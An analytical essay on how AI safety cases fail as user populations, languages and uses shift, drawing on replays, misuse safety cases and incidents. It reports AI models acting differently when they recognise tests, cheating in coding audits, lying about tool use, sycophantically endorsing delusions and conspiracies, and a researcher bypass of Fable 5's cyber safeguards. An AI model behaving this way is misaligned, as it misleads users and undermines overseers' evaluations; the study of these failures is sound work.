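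Even within the sampled group, misbehaviour rates for the typical category varied more during one model's deployment than they changed when OpenAI replaced the model. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, so it isn't a clean measure of the users' influence. Still, a developer who reassesses safety only when releasing a new model would miss it.

Forecasts get worse as the new users differ more from the old ones, especially when they use the system in new ways. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent OpenAI models. The predicted failure rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average, which is good for conversations two or three years old. But for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about the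 use of tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. People in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools, so the old conversations contained few chances for a model to fail in these ways.

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At four billion messages a day, a behaviour slightly rarer than that could occur almost 20,000 times. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results. They note that this would also fail if a new ability created risks that the old conversations don't bring out.

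### When the model recognises a test

Suppose the chain writes 6,000 test questions in the style of a worried teenager. Even if they match real teenagers' questions in topic, language and length, the model may be able to detect that they are a test.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

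That matters if models behave differently in the two settings, and *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values slant their answers, provides some evidence that they do. When the researchers added a sentence to each prompt telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the slant shrank greatly in almost all the models they tried.

Other studies found little change in behaviour when tests became more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated tester real codebases, instructions and tool descriptions. Its tests became much harder to tell from real use, and their realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models cheated about as often as before. Anthropic likewise found broadly similar rates of misbehaviour in most models when it made another set of tests more realistic.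 Neither set of tests became fully convincing, so behaviour could still differ more between the most realistic test and real use. On this evidence, recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour a lot and sometimes hardly at all, and a developer can't tell which applies without measuring it.

Bishop and Povyakalo's formula can be applied by putting conversations that look to the model like real use in one class and those that look like tests in another. The first class makes up about 95% of GPT-5.2's real conversations but at most 1.1% of any group of conventional tests. That makes the scale factor at least 86, so 3,000 clean tests would count as 35 at most. This is again a worst case, because it allows the model to behave in any way when it sees no sign of a test. A developer who could show that recognising a test makes little difference to a particular behaviour would have good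 grounds for merging the two classes.

Replayed conversations largely solve this problem for existing users. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. But the pharmacy chain has no teenagers' conversations to replay until teenagers start using the app. Before then, it can test with real questions from other people or with invented questions that the model may recognise as tests.

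## What have changes in real user populations shown?

ChatGPT has been through a change similar to the one in the invented pharmacy chain example. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracked the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The early users were disproportionately men. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the share of users with typically feminine first names rose from 37% to 52% in 18 months, and that by May 2025 adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

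OpenAI has gone on publishing such figures. Rijo went through its latest release, for which a language model sorted a million messages a month from adults on individual plans:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
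| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

These changes could undermine the claim that the tests resemble real use. Media requests grew 4.4-fold, so in the worst case 3,000 failure-free tests on the July 2024 mix would count as only about 680 by September 2026. This growth is much smaller than the 51-fold change in Bishop and Povyakalo's example, but the categories are very broad, and narrower ones may have grown far more. Local changes can also be larger than global ones. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

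The change in users explains only part of these shifts, because the products changed too. OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and media requests increased. Some of the fall in programming may come from people moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which these figures exclude. Those people still use OpenAI's models, but a safety case for ChatGPT doesn't cover what they do in Codex.

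### New languages

OpenAI found that by June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown fastest as a share of users since July 2023, and each had at least a million active users.

A claim that the model refuses harmful requests as reliably as it did in the English tests could fail in these languages just because the users are different. In the tests described earlier, the claim would have failed for Llama-3.1-8B and held for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. However, the Llama test didn't include Uzbek, Kazakh or Burmese.

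A million users who share a language make up less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, but if each sends three or four messages a day, together they send more than three million. If the failure rate in their language were one in 100,000, they would encounter more than 30 failures a day.

### Rare groups become large ones

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show possible signs of a mental health emergency, or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, in a given week. The shares are small, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so they represent many people.

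| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | At 100 million users | At 800 million | At 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign. The columns for 100 million and 1.2 billion users are based on the same shares, though the shares may well change as the user base grows.

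To estimate these shares, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and looked for matching conversations in real traffic. It warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods and its users' behaviour change. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users are planning suicide in a given week. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users would flag 0.14% of all users, close to OpenAI's figure, but seven in ten of those flags would be false alarms. The detector would also miss people who are in danger but never say so.

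Even if the estimates are far off, they are enough to refute a claim that people in crisis are too rare to need special provision. At 100,000 users, OpenAI's estimated share would mean 150 people a week with signs of suicidal planning, and a small team could read all their conversations. The same share of 800 million users would be 1.2 million people a week, too many for any team to read their conversations.

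These are counts of people at risk, but a safety case also needs an estimate of how often the chatbot responds badly to them. OpenAI estimated that a version of GPT-5 improved with clinicians' help gave 65% fewer undesired responses in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't publish the rate before or after. It did publish a score of 91% on more than 1,000 test conversations on the same topics, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses, so the remaining 9% shouldn't be applied to the 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* cautions that error rates on its new mental health tests don't represent average traffic. Clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of the responses they rated, so the definition of a bad response is itself uncertain.

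Growth would cancel out a 65% reduction in the rate of bad responses once there were 2.9 times as many such conversations. If the number of users grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion and nothing else changed, there would still be only about half as many bad responses as before the improvement.

In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI reported further progress on its tests but gave no new estimates of how many users show these signs.

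### Did the chatbot cause the distress?

OpenAI has replied to these numbers that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with enough users will have some in crisis. That is true but incomplete. If 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, that doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, and it may have helped some of them.

Comparing the share with the rate in the general population wouldn't settle the matter. Surveys often cover the past year, while OpenAI's figure covers a single week. People in distress may also be more likely than others to talk to a chatbot, which would raise the share among users even if the chatbot helped them.

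A randomised trial would be much better evidence. Researchers could assign people by chance to different versions of a chatbot, or to none, and compare how they fare. The MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial of ChatGPT use and emotional wellbeing, but it cautions in *OpenAI MIT research collaboration* that not all the findings from its work with OpenAI clearly show cause and effect.

Trials of rare outcomes have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.18% of users a week, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290,000 people in each group. A university would struggle to recruit that many, but OpenAI could include them in its next comparison of two model versions using less than 0.1% of its users. It would also have to measure the outcome outside the chat, for instance with a questionnaire. If it only counted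 worrying conversations, a version that people found easier to confide in would look more dangerous even if it made nobody worse.

The base-rate reply is weakest for emotional attachment to ChatGPT, since nobody could be attached to ChatGPT if it didn't exist. Some attached users might otherwise have had a close friend, and others might have had no one, so it is still unclear how much harm the attachment does.

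The reply also doesn't justify a safety case that made no provision for people in crisis. A pharmacy doesn't cause its customers' illnesses, but it is responsible for giving them the right dose. Similarly, the base rate explains why so many suicidal people use a chatbot, but it doesn't excuse giving them dangerous answers.

### An update that passed its tests

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed the company's tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions.

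OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, OpenAI had run several kinds of test:

- Its standard test sets, including those for behaviour, generally gave good results.
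- Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off".

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and went with the users. It later called this "the wrong call".

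The A/B test failed because of how OpenAI judged the results, not because the test differed from real use. Users often like agreeable answers, so a test that relied on their approval could count flattery as a success. The test used real users with real questions, so its profile should have been close to the operational profile, and a larger test would probably have given the same result.

OpenAI had also started training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The training and the A/B test therefore both relied on users' approval. If a developer trains a model to win users' approval and then tests whether they approve, a good result is weak evidence that the model is good for them.

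A sycophantic update to GPT‑4o showed that an update can pass the standard tests and please users but still be unsafe to release. The main cause was a change to the model, but a change in use made the failure more serious. OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Excessive praise could do far more harm when someone asks about a plan to cut off their family than when they ask about a spreadsheet. The number of users didn't cause the fault, but it greatly extended its reach. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault that lasted a few days could affect an enormous number of people.

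The model was called GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year, and didn't announce this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A safety case that required a review only when a model had a new name would not have triggered a review for any of them. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even when the A/B test results look good.

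### Longer conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) explains that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation goes on. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many more messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

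A claim that ChatGPT directs suicidal people to help could therefore hold in every test that uses short conversations but fail for the people who talk to it longest. This could happen even if the model and the number of users stayed the same.

Part of the problem arises when a safety case counts each message as a separate demand, because it then treats the 300th message of a desperate user's conversation like the first message of an ordinary one. Suppose each reply in a sensitive conversation has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the safeguards. If the safeguards never weaken, the chance of at least one such reply is 1% over ten replies and 26% over 300. If the failure rate rises to one in 100 after the first hundred replies, the chance over 300 replies is 88%. A test made up of ten-message conversations would not detect that rise.

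OpenAI also finds that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day. They may be starting more conversations rather than having longer ones, but a developer that assumes a typical conversation length has good reason to keep checking that assumption.

OpenAI has since worked on the problem. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it announced that further changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Whether that means a relative increase of 50% or a rise of 50 percentage points, the model could have responded safely at most two-thirds of the time before the changes. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier 95% unless the second set of tests was much harder, so reliability figures like these are of little use without a description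 of the test.

The May changes also deal with risk that builds up over several conversations. Someone might reveal an intention to hurt themselves in one chat, then ask a question in another that seems harmless on its own. ChatGPT can now draw on short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, these notes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. Testing whole conversations one at a time isn't enough for such cases, so the safety claim has to be about a person's use over time.

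### Younger users

OpenAI originally set one standard of ideal behaviour for all ChatGPT users. In August 2025 it said that as ChatGPT grew, it had begun adding protections for users it knew to be under 18, including stricter blocking of self-harm content. It also said it would soon introduce parental controls and was looking into letting teenagers name a trusted emergency contact, with a parent's oversight.

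Here, the claim that one standard of behaviour is safe enough for everybody failed because of who the users were. The replacement is more cautious but makes its own deployment assumption, that OpenAI can tell who is under 18. A 15-year-old who signs up as an adult could get an adult's answers. OpenAI partly allows for this uncertainty by also applying stronger blocking to people who haven't logged in.

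Public usage data are little help in checking that assumption, because OpenAI's published figures on topics, ages and languages all leave out users under 18. The figures don't show how many minors use ChatGPT or what they ask it, so an outside reviewer would need that information from OpenAI.

### Conversations that people rate highly

Evidence from another chatbot suggests that the approval problem behind the GPT-4o update is not unique to OpenAI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, lead them to adopt the AI's moral judgments over their own, or get them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually can't show whether the person was affected.

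One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming their belief that the government was spying on them. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second.

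Some users ended relationships because of conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, and others sent messages it had written and immediately regretted them. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

These rates are approximate. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level is the difference between "moderate" and "severe". Small errors matter a lot when the category is so rare. The screening step also missed just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

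Growth in use alone would invalidate a claim that few people are affected because severe cases make up less than one conversation in 1,000. The overall rate also depends heavily on what people talk about. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If ten percentage points of Claude's use moved from software to relationships and the rates within each topic stayed the same, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points. At 100 million conversations a day, that is at least 700,000 more conversations with moderate or severe potential each day. ChatGPT's use has moved away from work and programming, but its rates could be quite different because its models and users are different.

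In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. People who had adopted a false belief also gave more positive ratings than average, while people who had acted against their values were much less positive, often because they had come to regret what they did. A developer that relies on user ratings to detect problems would therefore miss many of the people who don't know they have been misled.

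In the same sample, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. Risky topics became more popular, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within those topics. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase was spread over several months, so the new models probably weren't the only cause. More vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations, or users may have become more willing to talk about their problems. A safety case that assumed a stable rate would have failed, and its developer wouldn't have known whether to fix the model or plan for different users.

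Replays like OpenAI's could help separate these causes if a developer ran both the old and new models on conversations from before and after the rise. If both models gave more harmful replies to the newer conversations, the users or their requests had changed. If the new model gave more harmful replies to both sets, the cause was the model. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated ones for their history. A developer would therefore have to plan such a comparison in advance. A replay also covers only the next reply, so it would miss how a model and a user can lead each other further astray over hundreds of messages. To measure that, the developer would have to randomly assign users to the two models over the same period and compare whole conversations.

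## Do claims about misuse hold when more people have access?

Almost everyone in those ChatGPT and Claude conversations meant no harm. A claim about misuse concerns the very few users who intend harm, and a company can gain a hundred million customers without learning whether any of them do.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could use numbers to argue a claim about misuse. The paper's imaginary developer runs an AI assistant on its own servers. Tests have shown that the assistant could help someone cause a disaster, so the developer can't argue that the assistant lacks the ability and has to rely on safeguards. It trains the assistant to refuse, screens requests and answers with classifiers, checks identities, bans accounts, pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains its models every day against the jailbreaks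 it learns of.

The argument follows the five steps in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states which attackers and which harm the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, tests them, responds to the results, and assembles everything into a safety case.

### The claims

The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of some class of large-scale harm above a threshold, *T*. Three claims support it:

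- The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- While the safeguards and procedures are in place, the risk from that help stays below *T*.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The first claim is therefore already about users, and it rests on expert judgement of what the assistant can do. If a well-funded team of specialists could get dangerous help from the assistant, the first claim would be false and the rest of the case wouldn't cover that team.

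Most of the argument supports the second claim, which depends on three others. The developer must correct a dangerous deployment within a month of noticing that risk is rising towards *T*. Its tests must give a cautious upper bound on the risk one month ahead. That bound must currently be below *T*.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

The tests measure how long it takes to get dangerous help past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents all the steps needed to cause harm. A red team, a group the developer pays to attack its own system, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

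Bans would interrupt this work, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks, and the developer uses its results to set how much time to add. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

This evidence counts only if the testers are at least as good as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues claim that individual testers are more competent on average than individual novices, have similar resources, and have strong incentives. To support this, the developer hires skilled people, pays them large sums for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company.

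But that compares individuals, and a large crowd of users will try more approaches than a small test team. Clymer and colleagues partly deal with this by continuing the tests after release and letting testers search the internet and buy methods, as an attacker could. These tests should catch a weakness once it is public, but they may miss one that a small group keeps secret.

### From effort to risk

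To turn effort into risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. The risk in any scenario is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The function *f* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The integral averages *p* over all attackers, so it gives the chance that a typical attempt succeeds.

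The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Only *p* differs between the two scenarios. Safeguards lower *p* by using up the attacker's time. If *r* requests take 30 days without safeguards, and getting them past the safeguards takes another 90, then an attacker facing safeguards needs 120 days to have the same chance of success as in 30 days without them.

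In the following example, every number is invented. Safeguards make everything take four times as long, as in that calculation.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | With a safeguarded assistant | With an unprotected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 4 months | 25% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 16 months | 5% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
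| Average attempt | | 0.075% | 0.15% | 1.64% |

A success kills 1,000 people, and the safety case allows the assistant to add at most ten expected deaths a year.

| | 10 attempts a year | 20 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths with no assistant | 7.5 | 15 |
| Expected deaths with a safeguarded assistant | 15 | 30 |
| Uplift | 7.5: pass | 15: **fail** |

The case stops holding between 13 and 14 attempts a year, even though the assistant, the safeguards and the test results stay the same. The developer might not know which side of that threshold it is on. The model uses estimates from surveys of experts for *a*, *D*, *f* and the chance of success with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but generally better than no model.

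### Attempts are not users

The number of users appears nowhere in the formula. Growth can affect the result in three ways.

Growth in users can give more would-be attackers access to the assistant. People without access have the same chance of success whether or not the assistant exists, so *a*, the number of attempts, only needs to include attempts by people who can use it. Suppose 40 people a year would make an attempt in any case and ten of them have access. If the developer opens the assistant to more countries and 20 of them have access, *a* doubles and the safety case fails. Once all 40 have access, another hundred million users add nothing to *a*. A chatbot that anyone can use with a free account may already be close to that point, so growth from 800 million users to 1.2 billion might barely change *a*.

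Access can also prompt attempts that nobody would otherwise have made. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts a year, spread evenly over time, and assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Suppose instead that access to the assistant leads ten more people to try, in addition to the original ten. The risk is 30 expected deaths with the assistant and 7.5 without it, so the uplift is 22.5. Setting *a* = 20 both with and without the assistant gives an uplift of only 15. This omits a third of the uplift because the newcomers would have done nothing without the assistant, so all of their risk counts.

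Finally, a larger group of users finds and shares more weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues give this as the reason safeguards can become less effective after release, and they point out that the people who find and publish a jailbreak need not be attackers themselves. A published jailbreak changes *p* and can leave *a* unchanged. It also breaks the assumption that attempts are independent, since everyone who uses it benefits at once. The formula for expected deaths still works without independence, but the red team's measurements from before the jailbreak appeared no longer apply.

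In the example, if a method made the safeguards useless for a whole year, the uplift from ten attempts would rise to about 157 deaths. A 1.7% chance of such a year is enough to push the expected uplift over the limit of ten. Suppose that each million users have an independent one in 10,000 chance per year of finding and publishing such a method. With 100 million users, the chance that somebody does is 1%, and the case passes. With a billion users, the chance is 9.5%, the expected uplift is about 22 deaths, and the case fails, even though no more people have tried to cause harm. Real users would often find the same weaknesses, so the chance would probably rise more slowly.

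Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, but say that all of them can be made conservative. For the number of attempts, that means choosing a figure well above the experts' best guess. The safety case should then state that figure as part of its scope ("this holds for up to 13 attempts a year"), so that someone can check whether it still holds when more people get access.

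### How long a developer has to respond

The scenario in which safeguards are useless for a year assumes that the developer does nothing. In the example safety case, the developer keeps testing and has one month to fix a problem or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case to see whether a month is fast enough. Attackers begin at random times, and then a universal jailbreak appears. This is a simple method that gets the assistant to answer any request as if it had no safeguards. From that day, every attacker progresses as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant. The risk doesn't jump immediately, because attempts take a long time. In the simulation, it crossed the threshold three months after the safeguards failed, so a developer that acted within one month would have two months to spare.

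The three-month figure comes from example parameters, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary. The margin also depends on *a*, since risk in the simulation is proportional to the number of attempts. As a rough illustration, suppose the risk starts at 40% of the threshold and rises by 20 percentage points a month after the safeguards fail, reaching the threshold in three months. With twice as many attempts, it starts at 80%, rises by 40 points a month, and reaches the threshold in two weeks. The case would still pass while the safeguards held, so a developer who only compared the current risk with the threshold wouldn't notice that the one-month rule had become too slow.

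The simulation also assumes that publishing the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. That seems optimistic, because news that the safeguards have failed would likely attract more attackers. These new attackers would start from scratch, though, so they would add to the risk later than people already partway through an attempt.

Clymer and colleagues say a month is far too long when a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

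### When the staff run out

Meeting the one-month rule depends on people as well as software. In the example safety case, people have to review the worst incidents, report users to the police, check reports of jailbreaks, and decide when to restrict access. If use grows, the developer can add computers so that the classifiers can handle the traffic, but the number of staff doesn't grow automatically.

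Delays become serious even before reports arrive faster than staff can deal with them. In the simplest model of a queue, where reports arrive at random and vary in how long they take, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) days. Here *μ* is the number of reports the team can handle per day and *λ* is the number that arrive. For a team that can handle ten a day:

| Reports per day | Average time to deal with one |
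|---|---|
| 5 | 5 hours |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.9 | 10 days |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit |

If a team that is busy half the time took on twice the work, its delays would never stop growing, even though it appears to have enough time. Any limit a safety case sets on its reviewers' workload should therefore be well below their full capacity.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a very capable model with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards intervene in under 5% of sessions on average. A product with ten million sessions a day could still have almost 500,000 interventions a day, far too many for staff to read. Fable 5 instead passes the blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers them automatically.

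Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) traces the controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. Anthropic withdrew the model and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

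The repair took less than three weeks, within the one-month rule. But nobody could use the model during that time, so the episode doesn't show how quickly Anthropic could have fixed the bypass while attackers still had access. The bypass also seems to have provided little or no uplift. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration.

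In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. After the incident, it began setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to rank those reports, which would let staff deal with the worst first. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find out about. The first criterion is close to uplift. The last score can change even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same, for instance when a technique that only a few specialists knew becomes widely available online. A developer would therefore need to rescore old reports as jailbreaks become better known.

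### One model for two groups of users

Developers can also control *a* directly by choosing who gets access. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

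The two versions need different safety cases. For Fable, the developer can assume that attackers will have access and argue that the safeguards slow them down too much. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so its safety case has to rely more on the claim that hardly anyone with access will misuse it.

The invented numbers from earlier illustrate the strength and weakness of that second argument. Without safeguards, each attempt adds about 16 expected deaths. If ten people in 100 million make an attempt each year, a programme of 1,000 organisations with 100 staff each would produce an average of one attempt every hundred years. That adds 0.16 expected deaths a year, far below the limit of ten.

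But an outsider might gain access to an insider's account. If that happens at one organisation in 10,000 each year, a programme of 1,000 organisations would have another 0.1 attempts a year, and the total uplift would still be below two deaths. With 10,000 organisations, the uplift would be about 17 deaths, and the safety case would fail. Vetted specialists might also be much more likely to succeed than novices, which would make the true figures higher.

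Growth therefore matters even when access is restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company extended Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners, but by November security teams and life scientists could apply through two verification programmes. The page's phrase "vetted organizations", like "anyone with a free online account", still fits after this growth.

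Monitoring also differs within the group. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. Some cybersecurity customers who already had zero-retention agreements can keep them for now, so a claim that Anthropic can review any Mythos user's data from the last month would be false for those customers.

### What an identity check can do

Identity checks make a ban harder to get round. In the example safety case, a banned novice has difficulty opening another account and may attract suspicion by trying. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer needs to measure this effect only once for a given set of checks. That is reasonable while the checks stay the same, but their example is login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. A developer that expanded abroad would probably need other checks, and if those were easier to defeat, each ban would delay an attacker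 less.

A check also tests only what it was designed to test. The export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. This shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model very quickly, but that a plan to restrict access to one group is useful only if the developer can already tell who belongs to it.

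### When nobody can withdraw access

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run the model on their own computers, gives up most of these controls. Once the files have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, as Baptista (2026) notes in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

Releasing a model's weights openly undermines two parts of the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. The developer can no longer promise to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, because it can't recall the copies. It also can't promise that the safeguards will stay in place. For a hosted assistant, Clymer and colleagues support that promise by arguing that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. With open weights, outsiders can modify the model and run it without the developer's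 classifiers or account bans.

A developer can still try to make the model less dangerous before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, by removing cyberattack material from the training data while keeping general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

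| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model solved well over twice as many as its predecessor, so the rest of its training added far more hacking ability than the cuts removed. Clymer and colleagues had called the effectiveness of this approach an open question, because dangerous knowledge often has harmless uses too. Moonshot's results fit that concern, since a model that writes software well is likely to be good at finding flaws in it.

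Moonshot also could not rely much on the safeguards in the previous version, Kimi K3. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found that these safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

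Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is an argument about uplift, since the model gives attackers little that is new if they can already download one that is better at hacking. DeepSeek's higher score supports the argument, but one test can't rule out that K3.1 Pro is better for some kinds of attack.

The argument also depends much less on the number of users than an argument from safeguards does, because it would hold for a billion people if the model really added nothing. Its weakness is that once a model is available to everyone, the next developer can include it in the baseline of tools that attackers already have. If five developers in turn each added nine expected deaths a year to that baseline, each would stay under a limit of ten, but together they would add 45.

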